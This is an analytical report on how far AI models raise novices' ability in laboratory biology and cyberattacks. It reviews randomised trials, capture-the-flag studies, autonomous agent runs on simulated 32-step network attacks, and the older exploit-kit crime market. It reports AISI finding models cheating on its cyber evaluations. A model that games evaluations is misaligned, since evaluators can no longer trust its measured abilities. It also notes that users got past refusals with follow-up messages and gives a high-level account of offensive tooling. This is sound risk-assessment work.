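*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple case of this. It asked o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid, so that the robot would join harmless pieces of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographed the robot's work surface and told the model where the materials were. When the code failed to load, the assistant pasted in the error message and asked the model to correct the code, but did not otherwise change it. All three attempts produced the correct DNA.

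The assistant contributed very little biology but made sure the code ran. The model had done worse in a simulated version of the task, which Liu and colleagues suspect was because it didn't always check its own work, even though it had the software to do so. With the real robot, the assistant kept trying the code until no errors remained. The model usually corrected each error after seeing it once, so a person who only reported errors may have made the difference between failure and success.

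Both the robot test and the task that most of Active Site's participants failed involved joining pieces of DNA. But the robot test left out the part where the models had misled those participants, because the assistant supplied suitable DNA and materials from the start. The kit also came with clear instructions and DNA meant for testing it. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, and the test had no comparison with a person working without the model. The result shows that a robot and an assistant can replace skilled hands for one well-documented procedure. A whole project would involve many procedures, some of which no robot in an ordinary laboratory can do.

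### Newer models and more practised people

By October 2026, the models in Active Site's trial were more than a year old. Participants had GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences. If so, these systems may help with the step that stopped most of the participants who were close to finishing. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

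After seeing the results, the forecasters still expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because models could raise the completion rate just by giving better help with the step where people who can do the rest are failing.

People with laboratory experience could also get more out of even the older models, because they would catch more wrong answers, ask more precise questions and need less help with basic technique. But many of them could already choose the right DNA fragments themselves or with ordinary software, in which case a model would add little. Active Site's results can't show which is true, because although half the participants studied biology or a related science, nobody had more than two weeks' practice at the main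 techniques. The trial found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit of models, but it could only compare people with almost no experience to people with slightly more, which is a poor guide to how much a model would help someone who has worked in a laboratory for years.

The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and gave participants what they needed to produce the virus even if they had failed to assemble the DNA. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not email an expert, post a question on a forum or study at home. How these restrictions affected the amount the models helped is unclear. Someone who could ask an expert would be more likely to succeed, but might also have less use for a model.

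In an article for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in real use, because participants are still learning to use the models and other companies may later build tools that make the models more useful. He still thinks the result shows that the risk in biology was lower than most experts had inferred from the models' test scores.

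The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of creating a major set of biology test questions. Finding good staff was the bigger difficulty, since the project needed four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so developers can't wait for a trial like this before every release. Righetti proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can do. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to measure.

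A six-month gap is tolerable only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem. The company can't do that once people have downloaded the model to their own computers, so the trial of such a model would have to come before its release. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

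## Cyberattack trials with people of different skill

A model that can run commands on a computer can carry out most steps of a cyberattack itself, so its operator needs to supply fewer skills than someone using a model for laboratory work. Trials from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models are quickly gaining the skills they still lack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the main randomised trial from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three attack chains on practice systems. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and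 Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The models worked as chatbots, so they gave advice and code but people had to carry out the steps.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated gains in completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

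A gain of 18 points would be large, but a trial of this size can't measure it well. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the margin of error would be roughly 20 points either way. The 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a margin of nearly 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest this difference may reflect the skill levelling found in studies of ordinary work, but they call the evidence limited. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

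### Getting started and carrying through

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the model gives people some basic skills or enough encouragement to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would be a gain throughout the chain.

Results on the later questions are harder to interpret. If people had to solve the early questions first, those who reached the later ones without AI were probably unusually skilled, while AI may have helped less skilled people get that far. The two groups could then do equally well on the later questions even if AI helped at every step. Testing each step separately would show whether it did.

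If the help stops after the early steps, more people will start a hard attack chain but few more will finish it. The help could still matter over a longer period, because someone who doesn't give up on the first day may learn the rest. The participants had only eight hours, whereas *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a single novice for longer.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower, so the true gain in speed could be larger.

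Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what people could get from models with some safeguards, whereas the models in Active Site's laboratory trial ran without the usual safety classifiers. Without safeguards, the models might have helped the same people more.

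### Who gets good work out of a model

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) examined how people use AI help in a capture-the-flag contest. In these contests, teams look for weaknesses planted in practice systems and prove they have found one by submitting a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The researchers studied 41 of the 95 people at a 24-hour contest that William & Mary, a university in Virginia, held on its campus. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Participants could use an assistant that ran three of Anthropic's models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from their conversations with it.

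Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the model by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the model to solve it. They also checked very little of what it suggested, typically sending back the output of a suggested command or piece of code within 23 seconds and rejecting fewer than 1% of these suggestions after looking at them. This was true even of participants who knew a lot about security and AI.

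People with more experience using AI on security challenges succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the model, compared with 27% for those with less. The experienced users more often guided the model through a problem in stages. The highest scorers generally knew about security too, so they could suggest a likely explanation and supply details the model didn't have, such as that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose.

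The lowest-scoring teams often gave the model the same challenge repeatedly without adding information, hoping for a better answer. This worked only 13% of the time. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting and missing context, both forms of handover loss, limited most teams more than the model's reasoning did. Handover loss also affected refusals, since 91% of refusals and similar errors occurred in the conversations of people with little AI experience.

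One participant with no security experience did much better by asking the model to explain unfamiliar ideas and then using its answers to give it new tasks. This person solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners, but said afterwards that not knowing what to ask had limited them most.

Skill with AI seemed to make up for some missing knowledge of security. Among people who knew little about security but had used AI a lot, 64% reached a middling or high score, while 85% of those with neither kind of experience solved one challenge or none. But Tang and colleagues measured skill with AI by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with it, so it partly measures practice at security challenges. The percentages also don't fit the paper's table of participants, which seems to allow for only three people with low security expertise and high AI expertise.

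Weaker teams also saw bigger gains at a much larger contest. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams without them, at a three-day contest in November 2025. An agent is an AI system that can run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. Overall, teams with agents solved challenges at about 3.2 times the rate of teams without them. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69. The best team without agents solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with them solved 32.

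Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training and wrote the report for people who might buy it. The teams chose whether to use agents, and those able to set one up may already have been more skilled. The top 5% of the AI teams was only about six teams. Some of the narrowing is arithmetic, because a team that already solves 60% of the challenges can't solve more than 1.7 times as many.

The contest's speed results contradict those of the RAND trial. Hack The Box found the largest advantage among the best teams, which solved challenges about four times as fast with agents, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. RAND's participants used chatbots, and perhaps only skilled people can keep up with a fast agent. But RAND's figures were not statistically significant and Hack The Box's teams were not randomly assigned, so it's unclear which group gains more speed.

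### When the person becomes the gap

Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the contest's challenges without human direction. They tried four agent programs, each with the same three models available to participants. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It took about four hours of running time and cost about $96 in model charges.

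Choosing the best of 12 combinations after the event makes the agents look somewhat better than a single attempt would, but the next two combinations would still have come third and fifth. The model mattered a great deal, since the winning program's score fell to 1,100 points with the weakest of the three models. Agents restricted to a fixed set of tools did much worse than those free to install tools and run commands.

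Most teams with access to these models therefore did worse than the best agents did alone. By Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio, human involvement reduced performance. Participants mostly blamed flawed reasoning and invented facts, but agents running the same models didn't have the same difficulties. A person who has to copy commands back and forth, and who leaves out much of what the model needs to know, can make the results worse than if the model had worked alone.

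People may still have something to add. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working at a 2025 contest with 16 challenges: people directing a model step by step, an agent working without human decisions, and people letting an agent work but stepping in when they thought it needed help.

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved, out of 16 | Success on web challenges | Success on reverse engineering |
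|---|---|---|---|---|
| People directing a model | 17 | 2.7 | 29% | 12% |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Agent with some human help | 3 | 7.7 | 33% | 44% |

At the William & Mary contest, people did better than agents only in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. A person who understands unfamiliar programs may therefore still be able to help an agent with such tasks. On web challenges, human help didn't improve on the agent's results.

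The groups are far too small to prove that the mixed approach is best. The three mixed teams solved five, nine and nine challenges, while the two agents solved five and six. The best team of people directing a model solved eight, more than either agent. (The paper's counts for individual challenges give the first group an average of 3.2, not 2.7.) Xi and colleagues warn that teams able to build an agent probably had more security experience. The comparison also leaves out teams that solved no challenges or didn't document how they solved them.

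A little arithmetic shows when a person stops being useful. Suppose an agent succeeds alone with chance $a$. A person watching it has a chance $r$ of rescuing a run that would have failed, and a chance $s$ of spoiling one that would have succeeded. The chance that the pair succeeds is

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)r$$

A person improves on the agent's solo success rate, $a$, only while $a$ is below $r/(r+s)$, where $r$ is the share of failing runs the person rescues and $s$ is the share of good runs the person spoils. Suppose someone rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 10% of good ones. That person helps until the agent succeeds alone two-thirds of the time. Someone more skilled, who rescues 50% and spoils 2%, helps until the agent succeeds alone about 96% of the time. As agents improve, novices should therefore become a hindrance well before experts do, unless they leave the agent alone.

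On RAND's challenges, agents now seem to have passed that point for most people. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. A person did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding, which can save a failing run but will rarely cause one to fail.

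Within months of the trial, agents were completing challenges that nearly all of its participants had failed. RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code now has these abilities. That is probably right for these challenges, but the people operating the agents in the retest had run the original trial, and no novices took part. One model also used progress that another had already made on the same system, so some successes may not have started from scratch.

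The retest both used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using agents was important by itself, since their agents outscored most teams but ran on models the teams could also use. The RAND trial is therefore still useful evidence about people who use a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to what a novice can do with an agent.

People have kept an advantage in challenges that involve more than a computer. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe a contest at which the leading team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the remaining three, one was so large that the organisers had to hand it out physically, one required someone to play a video game on a real console, and one involved manipulating the organisers in person. In other challenges,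 they write, the player is becoming a "middleman" who checks the model's output. Their study draws on observation and three interviews, so it shows what kinds of task remain but not how common they are.

### A 32-step attack with nobody helping

Most contest challenges test one or two skills, so an agent that solves them might still fail in a long operation. To test this, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and involves about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

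In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first end-to-end completions. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 runs. With only ten runs each, the rise from three completions to six could be due to chance.

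Even if the improvement was real, the model may not have changed much. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, and finishing 60% of the time would require about 98.4%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the completion rate, so a person who rescued the model only occasionally could also make a large difference. AISI didn't test this, because the model had no human help in any of these runs.

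Such rescues may matter most with weaker models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models that anyone can download, run and change. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released about seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run cost an estimated $46.

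AISI couldn't tell whether models get stuck because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they can't sustain a long plan. An operator with good general judgment but no security expertise might be able to help the model continue if the problem is planning, but would need the missing expertise if the problem is the step itself. Developers have much less control over how people use a downloaded model, so a skilled person using a slightly older downloaded model may be a more realistic danger than a novice using the newest one.

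The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. They are small and contain deliberate weaknesses, and the attack begins after someone has already gained access. No defenders watch for intruders, and the networks have little of the usual detection software. Setting off an alarm also doesn't count against the model. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

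On a defended network, each failed attempt could alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. Experienced operators might regain some of their value there, because they would know when to wait and which actions would attract attention. A novice who approves whatever the agent suggests would not add that judgment. Defenders can also use AI, and none of these tests measured how much it would help them.

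The scores may also overstate what models can do. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise a score without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, although a model that finds an unintended way through a practice network may also find one through a real network.

AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. It could measure whether these defences make a skilled person useful again by also having novices and experts direct the agents on those networks, and comparing their results with runs that nobody directed.

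## What short trials miss: months of learning with AI

Most of the trials described so far gave people hours or days. Someone planning serious harm may have far longer, and some past weapons programmes ran for years.

| Trial | Work | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Writing a laboratory plan | 5 hours |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Attacking practice systems | 8 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology tasks on a computer | Up to 13 hours for the longest task |
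| Anthropic | Writing a virology protocol | 16 hours over three or four days |
| Gupta and colleagues | Writing an attack plan | One or two days |
| Tang and colleagues | Security contest | 24 hours |
| Mouton and colleagues | Planning an attack in a team | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks |
| Active Site | Laboratory work | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |

Someone who spent 15 hours a week on a project would pass Active Site's total in eleven weeks and reach 780 hours in a year.

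With more time, an operator can learn the field, try again after failing, get better at using the model, and switch to a better model when one comes out. Someone with only a search engine can also learn the field and try again. Practice with a model and access to newer ones help only the person who uses AI, so these are more likely to widen the gap between the two over time.

### What ten attempts can do

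Suppose an operator with a model has a 5% chance of success at each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the operator can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success.

Suppose a person has a 2% chance of success at each attempt without the model and a 5% chance with it. Over ten attempts, those chances rise to 18% and 40%, so the absolute gain from the model grows from 3 percentage points to 22. The gain peaks at about 33 points after 30 attempts, then shrinks because people without the model often succeed by then too. After 100 attempts, the chances are 87% without the model and 99% with it. A trial that allows only one attempt can therefore badly understate how much a model helps someone who keeps trying.

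The 40% figure depends on how many attempts the operator can make and whether anyone notices the failures. If the operator can make only three attempts, the chance of success is 14%. If each failure carries a 10% risk that somebody notices and stops the project, the chance is 27% with ten attempts and only 34% with unlimited attempts.

Repeated attempts help less when the operator can't see the error. Suppose nine people in ten misunderstand the method in a way that ruins every attempt, while the tenth succeeds half the time. The average chance of success is still 5% on one attempt, but ten attempts raise it only to about 10%, and more attempts can't raise it above 10%.

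Learning from failure raises the chance of eventual success. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by 2 percentage points after each failure, ten attempts give a 78% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% if the chance stays at 5%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people who work with a model learn from their failures.

### Tutors and crutches

A carefully designed AI tutor can teach people quickly. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary results from a study led by the physics teachers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller. In autumn 2023, 194 students on a physics course took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, with two groups doing these in opposite orders. Tests before and after each lesson suggested that students learned about twice as much with the tutor. They scored an average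 of 4.4 after the tutor lesson and 3.6 after the class.

Some of this gain may come from letting students work at their own pace, which a person with a textbook can also do. The teachers had also written detailed instructions for the tutor and checked its behaviour in advance. A person planning an attack would have to learn from an ordinary chatbot, without a teacher to catch its mistakes. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) attributes the success of four AI tutoring programmes to designs that ask questions and help students find their own errors.

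Learning with an ordinary chatbot can leave people worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their textbook and notes.

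During practice, pupils with plain GPT-4 earned marks 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with the hint version earned marks 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the plain GPT-4 group did 17% worse than the textbook group, and the hint group did about the same. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

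The Harvard tutor introduced new material, while the Turkish pupils used AI to solve practice problems, where it is easier to let the model do the work. That may explain much of the difference between the two results.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people more like the capable operator who lacks one piece of expertise. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

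The group that used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 people without AI. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer in the group without AI met three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how the library worked.

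Speed and quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who only asked it for code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code were slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%.

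These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. But the pattern fits the Turkish result. AI seems to build people's skill when they still have to work out the solution, and to substitute for that skill when the model gives them the answer.

The results of an hour spent with a new software library are still a poor guide to what people would learn in a year of practice. Shen and Tamkin themselves note that skill usually forms over months or years.

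### One novice, almost a year

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* follows only one person, but for almost a year. She was a computer science student and one of the paper's two authors. She had about six years' experience of running and engineering computer systems, but her only security training was one university course. She practised on beginners' challenges and then attempted five from an Austrian national contest. She used an agent program called Cybersecurity AI, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet.

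She solved four of the five. The study compares her with 29 people who had tried challenges from the same contest and answered a survey. She made more attempts than their average on every challenge but spent less time on each attempt. In total, she made 59 attempts in about 23 hours. She could retry easily and quickly find out whether an answer was right.

On one challenge, the program couldn't use a debugging tool properly, so she did part of the calculation by hand. She solved it in seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours for the people surveyed. This is a small example of a person supplying a skill the model lacked, and it shows that doing so can be slow.

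The challenge she failed involved encryption. She made 20 attempts over ten hours, while one expert in the survey solved it on the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, all 20 would fail about 36% of the time, so this could have been bad luck. It seems more likely that she and the model lacked the same idea, in which case more attempts of the same kind would not have helped.

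She reported afterwards that she could do beginners' tasks without AI but might need help with advanced ones, though nobody tested this. The study didn't include a similar novice who spent the year learning without AI. Many of the people in the survey also used AI, and only 31% said they had no experience of bringing it into their work. Her success is therefore evidence that someone with a background in computing can reach this level with an older model, but not that the model was the reason or that a complete beginner could do the same.

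### Does an attacker need to learn?

For an attacker who keeps access to the model, the 48% improvement with GPT-4 in the Turkish trial is more relevant than the 17% loss in the exam without it. The loss matters to a school because its pupils will have to manage without the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin cite research that calls AI an "exoskeleton" because consultants without technical training lost their new data-science abilities when they lost access to it. Abilities that last only as long as access does may be enough for someone who wants to complete one project.

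An operator must learn enough to catch the model's mistakes. One who has let the model do the thinking for six months may be no better at spotting a wrong answer than on the first day. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the largest loss of skill was in finding errors.

Physical work is different, because someone who follows a model's instructions at the bench still gets hands-on practice. They may become good at handling cells without understanding why the method works, and that skill would be enough until something unexpected happened.

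An operator who depends on an AI model is also vulnerable to losing access to it. The company can close the operator's account or block certain requests, and one who has learned little will then be unable to continue unless they can switch to a downloaded model.

An operator may also gain by waiting for better models, without learning anything. In RAND's cyber retest, agents completed challenges that nearly all the participants had failed a few months earlier. A trial that uses the same models throughout can't measure this effect.

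### Time is not only on the attacker's side

People without AI also learn, so a model can help people succeed sooner without changing who eventually succeeds. In Active Site's trial, people with models grew cells sooner, but some of the internet-only group might have caught up with another month in the laboratory.

Motivation also fades. Even in that eight-week trial, 25 of the 153 participants fell short of attending nearly every session. A person who wants to cause harm may be more determined, but they may be working alone, with no staff to keep the project going. A model might keep them going by always suggesting something else to try, but if the suggestions keep failing, it could just prolong a hopeless project.

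Long projects leave traces, such as purchases, rented space and conversations with other people. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that someone discovers the plan. Over two years, the chance of discovery is about 52%. If a model shortens the project to six months, the chance falls to about 17%. Saving time could therefore be an important form of uplift, even if the model never makes an impossible task possible. But conversations with a company's chatbot are traces too. If they doubled the monthly risk to 6%, the chance of discovery over six months would be about 31%, which is still lower than the risk over two years without the model.

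### A six-month trial

On PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, a reviewer of Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal for uplift studies asks for experiments in which people work with a model over several days or weeks. A six-month trial would be harder but looks feasible.

A longer trial should use harmless laboratory tasks, because the operator still has most to contribute in laboratory work. Two groups of 80 people, one with AI models and one with only the internet, could attend two four-hour sessions a week for six months. Each person would get about 208 hours, a third more than Active Site offered. The participants should include people who have run difficult projects in other fields, not only students. Everyone would have a fixed budget for materials, so that retries would use up some of their money, and researchers would record every attempt.

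Every two months, participants would attempt a new task of similar difficulty. Those in the model group would also do a comparable task without the model, to show what they had learned. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a school trial with more than 6,000 pupils that did a similar check with a test one week later on both practised and unpractised material.

The model group should receive new models as they come out. To separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice, researchers could run the "continuous" trial that Righetti suggests in his article for METR, which recruits new participants as developers release new models. If newcomers and people with four months' experience use the same new model, the difference in their results shows roughly what the experience adds. Adding newcomers to the internet group as well would make the comparison fairer, since bench practice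 also helps people without AI.

The hardest part of a months-long trial may be keeping AI out of the internet group. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. In another pilot, about 25% did, even after clearer warnings. The researchers then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, but checking recordings is practical for an hour of work, not for six months of evenings at home. If a quarter of the internet group used AI, and the true success rates were 10% without it and 30% with it, the internet group would succeed 15% of the time, and the measured gain would be 15 points instead of 20.

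Without that problem, groups of 80 would have about a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%. Suppose that after two months, 5% of the internet group and 10% of the model group can complete a whole task. If the figures after six months are 10% and 40%, short trials have seriously understated what a person and a model can do together. If they are 35% and 38%, the model mainly helps people learn sooner. If both groups are still at about 10%, they probably lack something that neither time nor the model supplies, although the margin of error is about nine points, so the model could still have a small benefit.

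The tasks done without the model would also show how useful cutting off an operator's access late in a project is. If people still can't do the work alone after six months, blocking them then could stop the project. If they can, a developer would have to detect the misuse while people were still learning.

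## Exploit kits and crime services: an earlier case of skill for sale

People who couldn't break into computers could pay for that ability long before language models existed. From about 2006, criminals sold and rented out software that did the most technical part of an attack, and other sellers later offered many of the remaining steps. This trade is useful evidence because it involved real criminals over many years, not volunteers over a few hours or weeks. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how many of the same crimes would have happened without it.

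### How an exploit kit worked

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of a computer. An exploit kit was a package that ran on a web server and contained exploits for web browsers and their plug-ins, such as Flash and Java. When someone visited a page linked to the server, the kit identified the visitor's software and tried a matching exploit. If that worked, the kit installed whatever malicious program its customer had chosen.

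The customer didn't need to understand any of the flaws. According to Malwarebytes' *Tools of the Trade*, most kits had a simple web page where customers could see their victims and statistics, and some came with support and updates, so even people with limited computer skills could use them. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) reports that customers could rent a server running Blackhole, the most popular kit, for $500 a month. The kit's author handled the hosting and added new exploits.

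Customers of a kit still had to attract visitors and supply the malicious program. Some services attracted the visitors too, by paying website owners for them. These services then used a kit to infect the visitors' computers and charged their own customers for the installations. A fraudster who had a malicious program could therefore pay to have it installed without having to break into any computers.

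Grier and colleagues collected about 77,000 malicious web addresses and more than 10,000 programs such sites tried to install. Blackhole was behind 29% of the sites that delivered the programs. Of the compromised websites the researchers could trace to a kit, roughly three-quarters led to Blackhole or one rival, Incognito. The programs belonged to at least 32 families of malicious software, so a few kit authors were supplying break-in skills to many criminal businesses. The kits' true share may have been larger, because about half of the compromised websites led straight to a malicious file, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had played a part.

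### Dividing up the work

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) brings together about a decade of research on this trade. A single fraud could involve a dozen parties. Tool makers wrote the kits and malicious programs, access sellers infected computers and sold control of them, operators ran the fraud, and launderers turned the proceeds into money the others could spend. An operator who lacked most of these skills could still succeed if they knew whom to pay for them.

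Thomas and colleagues list a thousand infected computers in the United States or Britain at $100 to $180, or less than 20 cents each. At that price, the difficulty of breaking in was probably no longer what stopped most people from making money from other people's computers.

Ransomware gangs later divided their work in a similar way. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developers supply the software and usually the means of payment, while partners called affiliates break into organisations and share the ransom with the developers. Affiliates can also buy entry to an organisation from an access seller.

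Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier version of this arrangement among spammers. One group supplied the goods, payment processing and delivery, and affiliates earned a commission for bringing in customers. The group could accept hundreds or thousands of affiliates because the useless ones cost it nothing, and most may have been useless. The number of people who sign up for a crime service is therefore a poor guide to how many can commit the crime.

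The easiest services to use were "booters", websites that charge to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. Customers needed no technical skill. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues trace how this kind of attack changed from a protest tactic into a mass market, with many customers using it to disconnect opponents in online games. Thomas and colleagues found services for as little as $10 a month, and leaked records from one showed that over 300 customers had bought 48,000 attacks, an average of up to 160 each.

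A booter's customer gets what they paid for as soon as the target goes offline, but someone who rents an exploit kit still has to make money from the computers it infects.

### What criminals could and couldn't buy

In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017 to find out how much of a cybercrime people could assemble from ready-made parts. They identified 13 components that common criminal schemes need, such as malicious software, hosting and a way to get the money out, and looked for them among 44,000 listings. They found no listings for three components, including customer support for victims. The other ten were on sale, but often only in a narrow range.

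The revenue figures below are minimum estimates, based on the feedback that buyers left.

| What was for sale | Listings | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out products and services | 12,125 | $7.9 million |
| The nine other components together | 2,294 | $0.6 million |
| Exploits alone (one of the nine) | 115 | $0.02 million |
| Guides and tutorials | 5,049 | $2.6 million |

Cash-out products brought in about 93% of the revenue from components, but the most popular listings offered card numbers that the buyer still had to turn into cash. Some of these were computer-generated numbers that no bank had ever issued.

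Guides earned about four times as much as the nine other components together. Many people evidently wanted instructions for making money, but van Wegberg and colleagues note that buying a guide is not the same as paying someone else to do the work. A chatbot that only gives advice is more like one of these guides than an exploit kit, though it can also answer questions.

The FBI estimated that ransomware brought in over $1 billion in 2016. Van Wegberg and colleagues argue that profits this large should have drawn newcomers to the markets to buy parts for their own attacks, and that component sales should have risen sharply. Sales grew far more slowly than that, so they conclude that newcomers still faced serious barriers. They call the trade in ready-made cybercrime "spottier" than people had assumed.

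This argument has a gap because anonymous markets suit one-off sales between strangers, while criminals arranged subscriptions, affiliate schemes and deals between trusted partners elsewhere. Van Wegberg and colleagues found no listings for code that alters what a victim sees on a bank's website, yet Collier and colleagues describe people who paid a monthly fee for a service that set up this kind of attack. The market data are good evidence that a stranger couldn't easily buy a whole operation openly, but weaker evidence about what someone with the right contacts could buy.

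### Blackhole's author and the people who kept services running

Not every customer could get the best tools. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author had made enough money renting out his kit to start buying new exploits for a more expensive one, which he shared with far fewer people. The second kit appeared to be behind a wave of increasingly destructive extortion.

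Russian police arrested the alleged author, known as "Paunch", later that year. Other kits soon took Blackhole's place, as Grier and colleagues had predicted in 2012. Customers needed somebody with rare skills to keep a kit up to date, because exploits stop working as people update their software, but it didn't have to be one particular author. It's unclear how much crime the arrest prevented.

Thomas and colleagues give a better measure of how long such disruption can last. In 2008, network operators cut off McColo, a company that hosted some of the largest spam operations. Spam fell by over 35%, but the spammers moved to other hosts over the next five months.

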